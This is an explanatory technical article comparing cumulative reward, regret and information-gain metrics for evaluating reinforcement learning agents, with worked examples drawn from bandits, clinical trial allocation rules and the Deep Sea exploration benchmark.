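# Regret and information-gathering metrics against cumulative reward in evaluating reinforcement learning agents

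## How reward, regret and information score the same agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the *agent*, learns to make decisions from numerical feedback on its actions. The agent acts on an *environment*, which could be a board game, a simulated racetrack or a person with a phone. At each step, the agent observes something about the environment, takes an action and receives feedback as a *reward*, which its designers have set up so that higher is better. Engineers have used the method to play Go, to race cars in a simulator and to decide when a health app should suggest a walk.

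An agent starts out not knowing which actions yield the most reward, and while it examines a new option it forgoes the reward from a familiar one. Textbooks call this the exploration–exploitation tradeoff, and it makes agents hard to grade. If one agent inspects an option, or asks someone about it, before committing, while another simply guesses, the careful agent will often finish the evaluation with less reward. Whether it is the worse agent depends on what the evaluator wanted to measure. Evaluators can score the reward itself, the *regret* (a shortfall against some better-informed policy), or the information that the agent gathered. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) already complained in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* that the field was using several incompatible measures of learning performance.

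### Policies, environments and horizons

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it has observed. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lets the rule depend on the whole history of observations, actions and rewards, so a method that learns as it goes is also a policy. Under this definition, "inspect the new option, then take whichever is better" is a single policy, even though the final action depends on the result of the inspection.

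The standard model of an environment is the *Markov decision process*. The environment is always in some state, such as a position on a board. Each action yields a reward and moves the environment to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A *bandit*, named after the slot machine, is the simplest case. The agent chooses among several arms, each with an unknown probability distribution over rewards. Pulling an arm does not change any of these distributions. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes bandit learning as the special case of reinforcement learning in which actions have no delayed consequences.

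Many environments run in *episodes*. After a certain number of steps, the environment goes back to a starting state, while the agent keeps what it has learned. The *horizon* is the number of steps or episodes over which the evaluator scores the agent. Changing only the horizon can move a careful agent from the bottom of a ranking to near the top.

### The scores

Write $M$ for the environment, $\pi$ for the policy, $T$ for the horizon and $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$. *Cumulative reward* is the sum of everything the agent collects, including what it collects while still learning. Since both the environment and the policy may involve chance, theorists usually work with its expected value:

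$$G_T(\pi, M) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

*Cumulative regret* is the reward that a comparator would have collected over the same horizon minus what the agent collected. The usual comparator is an optimal policy that knows the environment from the start. If $G_T^*(M)$ is that policy's expected total, then

$$R_T(\pi, M) = G_T^*(M) - G_T(\pi, M)$$

*Simple regret* concerns only the agent's final choice. In a bandit where the best arm pays $\mu^*$ on average and the agent, after $T$ rounds of experiment, recommends arm $J_T$, it is

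$$s_T = \mu^* - \mu_{J_T}$$

*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) proposed this score for problems where experiments use up a budget of time or money and payoffs along the way do not matter. Its motivating example was a Go program that simulates games before picking a move. Simulating a bad line of play takes as much computing time as simulating a good one, so there is no reason to penalize the program for trying the bad line.

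Regret depends on the environment, and the agent's whole problem is that it does not know which environment it is in. One remedy is to average. *Bayesian regret* is the mean regret over a stated prior distribution $P$ of environments:

$$BR_T(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P}\left[R_T(\pi, M)\right]$$

The alternative is to take the maximum. *Worst-case regret* is the largest regret the agent suffers anywhere in a stated set $\mathcal{M}$ of environments:

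$$WR_T(\pi) = \max_{M \in \mathcal{M}} R_T(\pi, M)$$

*Information gain* leaves reward out altogether. It is the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty about some stated unknown once it sees the outcome $o_a$ of an action $a$. With $H$ for entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, and with the environment itself as the unknown,

$$I(a) = H(M) - \mathbb{E}\left[H(M \mid o_a)\right]$$

The unit is the bit if the logarithms are base 2. An agent that starts with two equally likely possibilities and ends up certain has gained one bit. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists a version of this quantity among the intrinsic rewards, which designers add to an agent's training to encourage it to explore when the task itself gives little or no reward along the way.

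### Why regret and reward give the same ranking

The best possible total, $G_T^*(M)$, is a property of the environment and the horizon. It is the same number whichever agent is under test. For any two policies in the same environment, therefore,

$$R_T(\pi_1, M) - R_T(\pi_2, M) = G_T(\pi_2, M) - G_T(\pi_1, M)$$

Regret is the best achievable total reward minus the agent's total, so an agent that earns two points more has exactly two points less regret. The same holds for Bayesian regret, which uses the average of the best totals under the prior. Osband and colleagues note that minimising either one is equivalent to maximising expected cumulative reward. An evaluator who switches from reward to cumulative regret to be fairer to careful agents therefore doesn't change how the agents compare, as long as the environment (or the prior) and the horizon stay fixed.

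Measuring regret against a different policy does not change the ranking of agents either. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes regret against an oracle that knows the environment from regret against the Bayes-optimal policy, the best policy available to an agent that knows only the prior. For any given prior, the two differ by a constant, the Bayes-optimal policy's own regret against the oracle. Switching from the oracle to the Bayes-optimal policy therefore lowers every agent's regret by the same amount.

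The equivalence holds in expectation. Bubeck and colleagues compute regret from the average payoffs of the arms that an agent pulled, so a lucky draw from a bad arm does not lower it. In a single noisy run, one agent can therefore collect more reward than another and still have higher regret. This difference in ranking is sampling noise, and it disappears when results are averaged over enough runs.

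Regret is useful mainly because it has a natural zero, which an agent reaches by earning the best possible total reward. A total of 3.0 is hard to interpret without knowing whether the best possible was 3.1 or 300. Osband and colleagues add that any reasonable algorithm's regret per episode should shrink towards zero, so researchers can compare how fast it shrinks and how that speed depends on the size of the problem. But calculating regret requires knowing the best possible total. Gazi and colleagues point out that nobody knows this in real deployments, so the true regret is unobservable. In practice, regret is a score for theory and for test environments whose designers know that total.

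### One unfamiliar option and three ways to handle it

A small example shows how far the scores agree. An agent has five steps. A familiar option gives a reward of 0.6 per step. An unfamiliar option gives a fixed reward per step, which is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. The agent can also use a step to inspect the unfamiliar option, which reveals its reward but gives no reward for that step.

An agent that always takes the familiar option collects 0.6 in each of five steps, for a total of 3.0. An agent that inspects first collects nothing in the first step and then takes the better option for the other four. Each of those four steps yields 0.9 if the unfamiliar option is good and 0.6 if it is bad, or 0.75 on average, so the expected total is also 3.0. An agent that tries the unfamiliar option immediately collects 0.5 on average in the first step, learns from the reward whether the option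 is good, and then takes the better option for the other four steps, for an expected total of 3.5. An oracle would collect 4.5 if the unfamiliar option is good and 3.0 if it is bad, or 3.75 on average.

| | Stay | Inspect first | Try directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward if the option is good | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Reward if the option is bad | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Expected cumulative reward | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
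| Expected (Bayesian) regret | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Expected simple regret | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Information gained | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Expected reward and expected regret necessarily give the same order, with trying first and staying and inspecting tied for second. Trying the option at once is the Bayes-optimal policy here. Measured against that policy instead of the oracle, regret would be 0.5 for staying, 0.5 for inspecting and 0 for trying, each lower by 0.25.

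Staying and inspecting tie only because the horizon is five steps. Over $T$ steps, staying earns $0.6T$, inspecting earns $0.75(T-1)$ and trying earns $0.75T - 0.25$. With three steps, inspecting comes last, at 1.5 against 1.8 for staying and 2.0 for trying. With ten steps, it earns 6.75 against 6.0 for staying. The agent is the same in both evaluations, but the shorter one ends before the later gains from inspecting make up for the reward missed in the first step. A longer horizon never lifts inspecting above trying, because the two policies are identical after the first step, in which trying earns 0.5 more on average. At a hundred steps, that difference remains but is tiny next to totals of about 75.

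Decision theory defines the *value of information* as the expected reward from acting with an observation minus the expected reward from acting without it. For an agent that would otherwise stay with the familiar option, knowing the unfamiliar option's reward adds an expected 0.15 for each remaining step, or 0.6 over four steps. Inspecting the unfamiliar option gives up the 0.6 that the familiar one would have yielded in the first step, so the agent breaks even. Trying the unfamiliar option provides the same knowledge but gives up only 0.1, because the option yields 0.5 on average in that step.

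The number of bits gained does not track this value, since the agent gains one bit whether four steps remain or none. If the unfamiliar option gave a reward of either 0.5 or 0.1, finding out which would still yield one bit, but the information would be worthless because the familiar option is better than both. An evaluator who ranks agents by information gain alone will therefore credit an agent for learning things that could never change what it does. The information ratio is one attempt to put the two quantities on a single scale, by weighing the regret an agent incurs against the information it gains.

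A defender of cumulative reward can reasonably reply that it already accounts for the value of exploration. Murphy observes that an agent which maximises expected reward under a prior over environments explores by exactly the right amount without any bonus, because whatever it learns early affects the rewards it collects later. (Computing such a policy is intractable in all but small problems, so practical methods use approximations and bonuses.) On this view, inspecting deserves its lower score, but only if the rewards in the example are all that anybody cares about. In that case, the agent wastes half a point by giving up a step's reward to learn what it could have learned while collecting reward.

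### Harm that never reaches the score

Suppose a bad unfamiliar option does damage $D$ the first time the agent uses it, for example by breaking a tool or deleting a file. $D$ is in the same units as the reward, but the evaluator's score omits this damage. Trying still scores 3.5, but its real expected value is $3.5 - D/2$ because the option is bad half the time. Inspecting does no damage and is still worth 3.0, so it is the better policy whenever $D$ exceeds 1, regardless of the horizon. With $D = 10$, trying is really worth $-1.5$, but the agent that tries still ranks first in the table.

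Including $D$ in the reward fixes this. Expected regret for trying becomes $0.25 + D/2$, and cumulative reward then ranks the agents correctly, with caution scoring higher exactly when it is warranted. Cumulative reward therefore has no built-in bias against caution. It scores a careful agent unfairly low only when the horizon is too short for the agent to benefit from what it learns, or when the score omits the harm the agent was trying to avoid.

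The repair is harder than it looks, though, because somebody must foresee the harm and decide how heavily to penalize it. A sum also hides how the harm is spread. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, object that a regret bound does not distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones. In their example of drug treatment, rare severe complications and frequent minor side effects can add up to the same total. Some mistakes also end learning. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that where an agent can fall into a trap it can never leave, no policy can guarantee that its regret grows more slowly than the horizon.

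Switching to simple regret or information gain would avoid penalising caution, but it would also stop penalising recklessness, because neither score separates a safe inspection from a risky trial. Simple regret does not count time spent learning against the agent. In the example, it ranks inspecting ahead of staying, 0 against 0.15, but it also gives trying a perfect 0 however large $D$ is, since the agent's final choice is correct either way. Information gain is one bit both for the agent that inspected and for the agent that broke the tool.

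*Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024), a paper on planning by simulated search, recommends simple regret when the search runs in a simulator and only the final action has real consequences. It recommends cumulative regret when exploratory actions also have real consequences, such as breaking a tool. An evaluator also cannot demand the lowest possible value of both regrets, because Bubeck and colleagues prove that a tighter upper bound on cumulative regret leads to a higher lower bound on simple regret.

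### What changes when an evaluation covers several environments

In each environment, regret equals a constant minus reward, but the constant differs between environments. These differences don't affect how agents rank when the evaluator averages over environments, but they can change the ranking a great deal when the evaluator takes the maximum regret instead.

The two kinds of unfamiliar option in the example are in effect two environments. Ranked by lowest reward across the two, staying comes first with 3.0, followed by trying with 2.5 and inspecting with 2.4. Ranked by largest regret, trying comes first with 0.5, followed by inspecting with 0.9 and staying with 1.5. Staying has the highest minimum reward because the familiar option gives the same reward in both environments, but it has the largest regret because the agent misses out on 1.5 whenever the unfamiliar option is good. Worst-case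 regret also favours inspecting over staying, which were tied on expected reward.

Once the score includes the damage $D$, worst-case regret becomes a more cautious measure than average regret. Trying has a regret of $0.5 + D$ when the option is bad, which exceeds the regret of 0.9 for inspecting when $D$ is above 0.4. For average regret, the threshold was 1. The worst-case threshold is lower because the bad case gets full weight instead of half.

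Researchers disagree about whether that is wise. Osband and colleagues warn that designing for the worst case tends to produce algorithms that are overly conservative in representative environments, so they prefer an average under a prior. Gazi and colleagues also find minimax analyses, which look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, too conservative for many real applications. But someone has to choose the prior, and Murphy counts avoiding that choice among the advantages of regret minimisation. *Regret Minimization via Saddle Point Optimization* (2024) recalls that worst-case and Bayesian regret are dual to each other. The smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve equals an optimal agent's average regret under the least favourable prior. An evaluator who takes the worst case instead of stating a prior has therefore in effect adopted the least favourable one.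 In the example without damage, that prior gives the unfamiliar option a one-in-four chance of being good.

The scale of the rewards also affects the comparison. Suppose the best possible total reward is 100 in one environment and 10 in another. Agent A always acts as if it were in the first, and earns 100 there and 0 in the second. Agent B puts some effort into checking which environment it is in, and earns 92 and 7.

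| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 100 | 99 |
| Total regret | 10 | 11 |
| Worst-case regret | 10 | 8 |
| Mean normalised regret | 0.50 | 0.19 |

A beats B by one point on both total reward and total regret. B does better on worst-case regret, with a largest loss of 8 against A's 10. B also does much better on *normalised regret*, which divides the regret in each environment by the best possible total there. A's normalised regret is 0 per cent in the large environment and 100 per cent in the small one, while B's is 8 per cent and 30 per cent.

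Which ranking to trust depends on whether a point is worth the same in both environments. If the points are dollars, A is a dollar better off, and normalising would count each dollar in the small environment as ten. If two game designers chose the point scales arbitrarily, the sum is meaningless. Turner (2022) points out in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that regret in general depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying a reward function by ten leaves the optimal policy unchanged but makes every regret ten times as large, so he proposes measuring the proportion of attainable value that a policy loses.

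The example supports his argument. If the designer multiplies the small environment's rewards by ten, A still earns 100 in total but B now earns 162, so B wins on total reward even though neither agent behaves differently. Dividing the small environment's original rewards by ten reverses the ranking on worst-case regret, because A's largest loss drops to 1 while B's stays at 8. Normalised regret is 0.50 for A and 0.19 for B in every case.

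## A clinical trial: patients treated well against knowledge gained

In a trial that compares two treatments, the patients taking part do best if most of them receive the better treatment, which means low cumulative regret, while patients who fall ill later do best if the trial correctly identifies that treatment, which means low simple regret. These goals conflict because doctors can only learn how good a treatment is by giving it to someone. In bandit terms, each treatment is an arm, each patient is a step, and the reward is 1 if the treatment succeeds and 0 if it fails.

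Statisticians have used this example to motivate bandit theory since the 1930s. Yet *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) reported that nobody had used the theory's optimal solution in a real trial, and its simulations suggest a reason.

### Equal randomisation against the Gittins index

In the simulated trial, the standard treatment succeeds in 30 per cent of cases and the new one in 50 per cent. Under equal randomisation, every patient, from first to last, is equally likely to get either treatment. Villar and colleagues chose a trial size of 148 patients to give this design at least 80 per cent *power*, which is the probability that the final statistical test detects the new treatment's advantage. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 5 per cent and simulated each design 10,000 times.

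The main rival was the *Gittins index*, which Gittins and Jones introduced in 1974. It assigns each arm a number based on that arm's record so far, and the next patient gets the arm with the highest number. For an arm with record $x$, the index is

$$\mathcal{G}(x) = \sup_{\tau \geq 1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\tau-1} d^i r_i \mid x\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\tau-1} d^i \mid x\right]}$$

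Here $r_i$ is the reward from the arm's $i$-th further use, $d$ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later successes count a little less, and $\tau$ is a rule for when to stop using the arm. The index is the best average success rate a doctor can expect from trying the arm and stopping at the best time. If another treatment were known to succeed at exactly this rate, the doctor would be indifferent between the two. Always choosing the arm with the highest index maximises expected discounted successes when the supply of patients is unlimited, and it comes close to the best possible total in a trial of fixed length.

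An untested treatment is worth more than its expected success rate because the doctor can stop using it if it does badly. With a uniform prior and $d = 0.99$, its expected success rate is 0.5 and its index is 0.87. A treatment with one success in three patients has an index of 0.673, higher than the 0.650 of a treatment with five successes in ten. The Gittins rule therefore explores, but only as far as the knowledge leads to more successes among the patients treated under it.

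| Allocation rule | Expected successes | Cumulative regret | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 59.17 | 14.83 | 80.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 64.85 | 9.15 | 79.5% |
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | 66.03 | 7.97 | 79.9% |
| Current belief | 67.75 | 6.25 | 22.8% |
| Gittins index | 70.21 | 3.79 | 36.4% |
| Better treatment for everyone | 74.00 | 0 | – |

The Gittins rule cured 11 more patients than equal randomisation, and only about four fewer than a doctor who knew the best treatment in advance. But its statistical power was less than half that of equal randomisation.

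The reason is that the rule gave the standard treatment to only 19 patients on average, against 129 for the new one, and the smaller group limits how precise the comparison can be. With 74 patients in each group, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of about 0.079, so the true difference of 0.20 is 2.5 standard errors. With groups of 19 and 129, the standard error is about 0.114 and the same difference is only 1.8 standard errors. Also, if a treatment does worse than its true average for several patients in a row, the rule stops assigning patients to it, so its estimated success rate can't recover. Villar and colleagues found that this makes the losing treatment look worse than it is, which exaggerates the benefit of the winner.

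The Gittins rule stopped using the better treatment in only 0.35 per cent of runs, though. If hospitals adopted whichever treatment the rule favoured at the end, expected simple regret would be below 0.001. But the rule doesn't prove that this treatment is better, and a new treatment usually needs such proof before it replaces the standard one.

If later patients get the new treatment only when the test succeeds, and the standard treatment otherwise, simple regret is 0.20 times the probability that the test fails. This is 0.038 for equal randomisation and 0.127 for the Gittins rule. Compared with equal randomisation, the Gittins rule produces 11 more successes inside the trial but 0.089 fewer for each later patient, so it produces more successes overall only if there are fewer than about 124 later patients. A common disease has far more later patients than that, so equal randomisation produces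 many more successes overall.

Two other alternatives are *Thompson sampling* and UCB. Thompson sampling chooses treatments at random, giving a higher chance to those more likely to be the best. UCB adds a bonus to the estimated success rate of treatments that have had few patients, then picks the highest total. Under these two rules, about six or seven more patients were cured than under equal randomisation, and power was almost the same. The comparison slightly overstates their relative power, because their false-positive rates were 6.6 and 6.2 per cent, against 5.2 per cent for equal randomisation.

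### The trade-off theorem

The theorem of Bubeck and colleagues on the two regrets makes this conflict precise for bandits with three or more arms. Suppose an algorithm's expected cumulative regret after $T$ rounds is at most $C\varepsilon(T)$ whatever the arms' success probabilities are, where $C$ may depend on those probabilities but not on $T$. Now take any three or more arms with distinct success probabilities, none of them equal to 1, and let $\Delta$ be the gap between the best arm and the second best. Then there is an ordering of the arms for which expected simple regret satisfies

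$$\mathbb{E}[s_T] \geq \frac{\Delta}{2}\, e^{-D\,\varepsilon(T)}$$

for some constant $D$ that does not depend on $T$. The slower $\varepsilon(T)$ grows, the higher this floor is. (The bound has to allow for reordering because an algorithm that always picks the first arm has no regret at all when the first arm happens to be best.)

The proof starts from the case in which the best arm fails every time the algorithm tries it. The data then look the same as data from another problem in which that arm never succeeds. Pulling the arm is a mistake in that other problem, so the regret guarantee limits how often the algorithm can do it. A low-regret algorithm therefore stops pulling the arm after a small number of pulls, $m$. If the arm's true success probability is $\mu_1$, the chance of $m$ failures in a row is $(1-\mu_1)^m$, which gets larger as $m$ gets smaller. With $\mu_1 = 0.5$, ten pulls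 all fail about once in a thousand experiments, and twenty pulls about once in a million.

The same can happen to the worst arm. When the best and worst arms have both produced only failures, the algorithm cannot tell them apart, because swapping them would leave its data, and hence its recommendation, unchanged. Averaged over the two arrangements, it fails to recommend the best arm at least half the time, and each such error lowers the mean reward of the recommended arm by at least $\Delta$.

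For a fixed set of arms, the slowest growth in cumulative regret that a generally reliable algorithm can achieve is logarithmic, and UCB achieves it. Putting $\varepsilon(T) = \ln T$ into the bound gives a floor proportional to $T^{-D}$, so UCB's simple regret can fall only polynomially. Uniform allocation, which pulls all $K$ arms equally often and then recommends the one with the best average, does much better in the long run:

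$$\mathbb{E}[s_T] \leq \sum_{i:\Delta_i>0} \Delta_i\, e^{-\Delta_i^2 \lfloor T/K \rfloor}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is arm $i$'s shortfall against the best arm. This bound falls exponentially. Doubling the length of the experiment divides UCB's floor by a constant, whereas it squares the exponential factors in the bound for uniform allocation. The price is cumulative regret that grows in proportion to $T$, because a fixed share of pulls always goes to inferior arms.

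The theorem doesn't strictly cover the two-treatment trial, since it needs at least three arms, and it concerns very long experiments. In Bubeck and colleagues' simulations with 20 arms, UCB had lower simple regret than uniform allocation at moderate lengths, because uniform allocation wastes most of its pulls on plainly poor arms. Villar and colleagues saw something similar in a trial with 423 patients and four treatments, one of which was better than the rest. Thompson sampling did better than equal randomisation on both measures, with 88 per cent power against 81 per cent and 172 expected successes against 148.

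In *best-arm identification*, the goal is to name the best arm with high probability, and rewards collected along the way don't count. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes a strategy called Successive Rejects, which runs in $K-1$ phases and discards the worst-looking arm after each. Its simple regret is of order $\exp(-cT/(H \ln K))$ for a constant $c$, where $H = \sum_{i \neq i^*} 1/\Delta_i^2$ measures how hard the problem is and $i^*$ is the best arm. An arm whose mean reward is 0.2 below the best adds 25 to $H$, while one that is 0.02 below adds 2,500. Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2021), in *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification*, prove that no algorithm can be optimal for both best-arm identification and cumulative regret over a fixed horizon. Their algorithm has a parameter that shifts it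 towards one goal or the other.

### When both goals can be met

The conflict is milder than it may appear from the theorem. Bubeck and colleagues point out that if an algorithm recommends an arm at random, in proportion to how often it pulled each one, its expected simple regret is exactly its expected cumulative regret divided by $T$. An algorithm whose cumulative regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ therefore gets simple regret of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. In the worst case over all bandits, neither rate can be improved.

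This does not contradict the theorem, in which the gaps between arms stay fixed and uniform allocation does better as the experiment grows. In the worst case for an experiment of length $T$, the gaps are roughly $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is so small that they are hard to detect with uniform allocation too.

If the horizon covers everyone who will ever receive the treatment, cumulative regret already counts the later patients. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (Qin and Russo, 2024) analyses a version of this problem in which an experimenter tries treatments on members of a large population and may stop at any point to give one treatment to everybody who is left. Total regret includes both phases, and shorter experiments are preferable because they cost less to run.

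Standard Thompson sampling leads to long trials because it soon gives nearly everyone the apparent winner and gathers little evidence about the runner-up. Top-two Thompson sampling, a variant, draws treatments until two different ones come up, then uses the first with probability $\beta$ and the second otherwise. In a simulation with six treatments and a population of 100 million, Qin and Russo found that lowering $\beta$ from near 1 made the experiment far shorter with a negligible effect on total regret. They caution that their theory assumes a population large enough for the benefit of the right final choice to outweigh the losses from experimenting. With few patients, or treatments that hardly differ, it may be better to settle on a treatment quickly, even though it could be the wrong one.

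### Deployments that run one after another

All of this assumes that the trial measured what later patients want. Xu, Zhang and Murphy (2024) study cases where that assumption fails in *The Fallacy of Minimizing Cumulative Regret in the Sequential Task Setting*. In their model, an algorithm learns during a first task of $T$ steps. The designers then use its data to choose one fixed policy for a second task, and simple regret measures how good that policy is. Fixed policies are common because an algorithm that keeps learning needs extra infrastructure and constant monitoring. Between the two tasks, people may change the reward or the information available to the policy.

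One example is a health app that sends its users messages. In the first deployment, the reward counts healthy behaviour. Experts then notice that users respond to few of the messages, so they add the response rate to the reward for the second deployment. By then, the algorithm may have stopped sending messages that did slightly worse on the original reward, before it learned whether users respond to them.

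The worst-case bounds show how much this matters. If nothing changes between tasks, the product $\mathbb{E}[R_T]\,\mathbb{E}[s_T]$ cannot fall below a constant that depends on the number of situations and actions. This still allows both regrets to have their best worst-case rates. If the reward or the permitted policies change, the constraint becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[s_T]\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[R_T]} \geq \text{constant}$$

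An algorithm with the usual cumulative regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ then has simple regret of at least order $T^{-1/4}$, whereas pure exploration achieves $T^{-1/2}$. Ignoring constants, these rates are 0.1 and 0.01 after 10,000 steps.

Xu and colleagues recommend mixing some purely random actions into the first task, in an amount that depends on the length of the first task, $T$, and of the second, $T'$. If $T$ is at most $T'^{2/3}$, the first task should be all exploration. If $T$ exceeds $T'^{4/3}$, it needs no extra exploration. In between, a share of about $T'^{2/3}/T$ of its actions should be random. For a second task of 1,000 steps, the thresholds are 100 and 10,000 steps, and a first task of 1,000 steps should have about 10 per cent random actions. The theory leaves out constants, so these figures show how the amounts scale but aren't exact prescriptions.

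In simulations by Xu and colleagues, plain UCB drove average regret in the first task towards zero, but its simple regret in the second task stayed constant. With 10 per cent random exploration, the reverse happened. They designed these environments to be difficult by making the second task depend on the action that the first task penalises, and they acknowledge that other cases may be much easier. The conflict also depends on the second policy being fixed. If the second deployment could keep learning, it could do some of the missing exploration itself.

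### The trial's own patients

None of these results determines how much weight the trial's patients should get relative to later patients. Bubeck and colleagues would score a test of skin creams by simple regret, but a trial for a severe disease by cumulative regret, because the trial is also the patients' treatment.

*Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* argues that it is wrong to keep randomly assigning patients to therapies that are already doing badly. It also calls it unethical for trialists to avoid this dilemma by not looking at the results until the end. The opposing view is that a trial cannot count on benefiting its participants, because it is still testing whether the treatment benefits anyone. *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics* concludes that benefits to future patients must justify the risks. On that view, a trial fails if it treats its own patients slightly better but doesn't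 establish whether the treatment works.

*Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an early trial of ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs, which used an adaptive rule to assign critically ill babies to treatments. Eleven babies got ECMO and all survived, while the one baby who got conventional treatment died. The adaptive rule had protected babies, but with only one patient in the comparison group, the result persuaded few people. Researchers therefore ran a second trial with fixed randomisation, which assigned more babies to conventional treatment.

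The case for putting trial patients first is strongest when few others will ever need the treatment. *A Bayesian adaptive design for clinical trials in rare diseases* makes this argument, and Villar and colleagues' simulation of an 80-patient trial with four treatments supports it. Equal randomisation had only 30 per cent power and 36.0 expected successes. The Whittle index, a version of the Gittins index that accounts for how many patients remain, had 10 per cent power and 42.7 expected successes. Choosing equal randomisation would therefore mean nearly seven fewer expected successes, in exchange for a test that would still miss a real difference 70 per cent of the time.

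### Designs that ease the conflict

To protect the comparison group, Villar and colleagues propose a *controlled Gittins* rule, which gives every $K$-th patient in a $K$-arm trial the standard treatment and uses the Gittins index to choose among the new treatments for everyone else. In the 423-patient trial with four arms, this rule had 92.5 per cent power and 182 expected successes, compared with 43 per cent power and 198 expected successes for the plain Gittins rule. It works because the final test compares new treatments with the standard one, and data on the weaker new treatments add little. It doesn't help in a two-arm trial, where giving every second patient the standard treatment restores equal group sizes.

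Another option is a burn-in, an initial period of equal randomisation before the design starts to adapt. *Informed Burn-In Decisions in RAR* (2025) measures the resulting loss by comparing designs with a hypothetical one in which the better treatment is known and everyone gets it after the burn-in. This is a regret comparator that must also go through the burn-in. In the 148-patient trial, even this comparator would lose four expected successes to a 40-patient burn-in, because 20 patients would get a treatment whose success rate is 0.20 lower.

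*Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) found the familiar trade-off in most of its simulations. Aggressive rules such as the Gittins index and Thompson sampling helped patients but often had lower power, more bias and more false positives. In some settings, though, a small window allowed better patient outcomes with almost no loss in the quality of the evidence.

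Kundu, Dey and Biswas (2026), in *Randomized Adaptive Sequential Allocation and the Limits of Bounded Exposure*, examine randomized rules that favour the treatment with the better average so far but always leave some chance of the other. One such rule gives the next patient the treatment with the lower average with probability $\Phi(-\hat\Delta/c)$, where $\hat\Delta$ is the estimated difference between the treatments, $c$ sets the amount of randomness and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. If the true difference equals $c$, about 16 per cent of patients keep getting the worse treatment however long the trial lasts, so cumulative regret grows in proportion to the trial's length.

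Always choosing the treatment with the better average avoids this, and the smaller group eventually stops growing. But staff can predict the next assignment, which may influence whom they enrol and when. The smaller group can also be the one on the better treatment. In Villar and colleagues' simulation, the "current belief" rule, which works in nearly the same way, abandoned the better treatment in 17 per cent of runs. Kundu and colleagues propose reducing the randomness as evidence accumulates while still forcing an occasional assignment to each treatment. They prove that such a design eventually identifies the better treatment with probability one, while the share of patients on the worse treatment falls towards zero.

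## Deep Sea: a test where exploring costs reward before it pays

In some problems, an agent must take a long series of unrewarding steps before it learns anything that matters, unlike in a clinical trial, where every patient's outcome tells the doctors something about a treatment. Deep Sea reduces this difficulty to a small grid. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) includes it in *bsuite*, a set of short diagnostic tests that each target a basic skill such as memory or exploration.

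The grid has $N$ rows and $N$ columns. Each episode starts in the top left corner and lasts $N$ steps. At every step, the agent chooses one of two actions and drops one row, moving either left or right. A move to the right gives a reward of $-0.01/N$ and a move to the left gives 0. An agent that moves right at every step also collects a reward of 1 in the bottom right corner, so the total reward for a perfect episode is $1 - 0.01 = 0.99$ for any $N$. A single move to the left puts the corner out of reach until the next episode. The action that moves the agent right is set at random for each cell and never changes, so the agent cannot simply repeat one action.

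### Why random action fails

An agent that chooses actions at random has a probability of $2^{-N}$ of making $N$ correct moves in a row, so it needs $2^N$ episodes on average to reach the corner. That is 1,024 episodes for $N = 10$ and about 1.1 quadrillion for $N = 50$. The figure in the paper that introduced Deep Sea, "over a quintillion", is about a thousand times too high. In 10,000 episodes on the largest grid, the agent has about a one in 110 billion chance of succeeding even once.

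Many agents explore by *dithering*, which means they usually take the action that currently looks best but occasionally take a random one. In Deep Sea this can be far worse than acting entirely at random, because the agent learns from the small penalties to go left. One of the agents in bsuite acts at random 5 per cent of the time. If it prefers left in every cell on the route, it moves right with a probability of 2.5 per cent per step, and makes ten such moves in a row about once in $10^{16}$ episodes.

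*Deep exploration* means choosing actions for what they let the agent learn later as well as what they reveal immediately. In the original version of Deep Sea, which Osband and colleagues used to explain the idea, the corner holds a chest that is equally likely to contain a treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1. An agent that maximises expected reward in the current episode never goes there, because the chest is worth zero on average and getting there reduces its reward. Adding a bonus for information does not help if the agent looks only one step ahead. Once it knows which button moves it right in the first cell, pressing that button again reveals nothing new at that step, even though the agent cannot reach the chest without moving right.

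An optimistic agent can explore deeply. It assumes that the chest holds treasure until it finds out otherwise, and moves right wherever it knows how. In each new cell on the route it has to guess which button moves right, and half the time it guesses wrong. A wrong guess spoils that episode, but the agent now knows the correct button for that cell and can get further next time. Osband and colleagues calculate that the fastest possible learner, which behaves in this way, needs $(N+1)/2$ episodes on average. For $N = 50$ that is 25.5 episodes.

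Another way is to adapt Thompson sampling. Before each episode, the agent randomly draws one hypothesis that fits its data, then acts on it until the episode ends. It heads for the chest in about half of its episodes, so it should learn the best policy within $2N$ episodes. If it instead drew a new hypothesis at every step, it would keep switching between heading for the chest and avoiding it, and would rarely get there.

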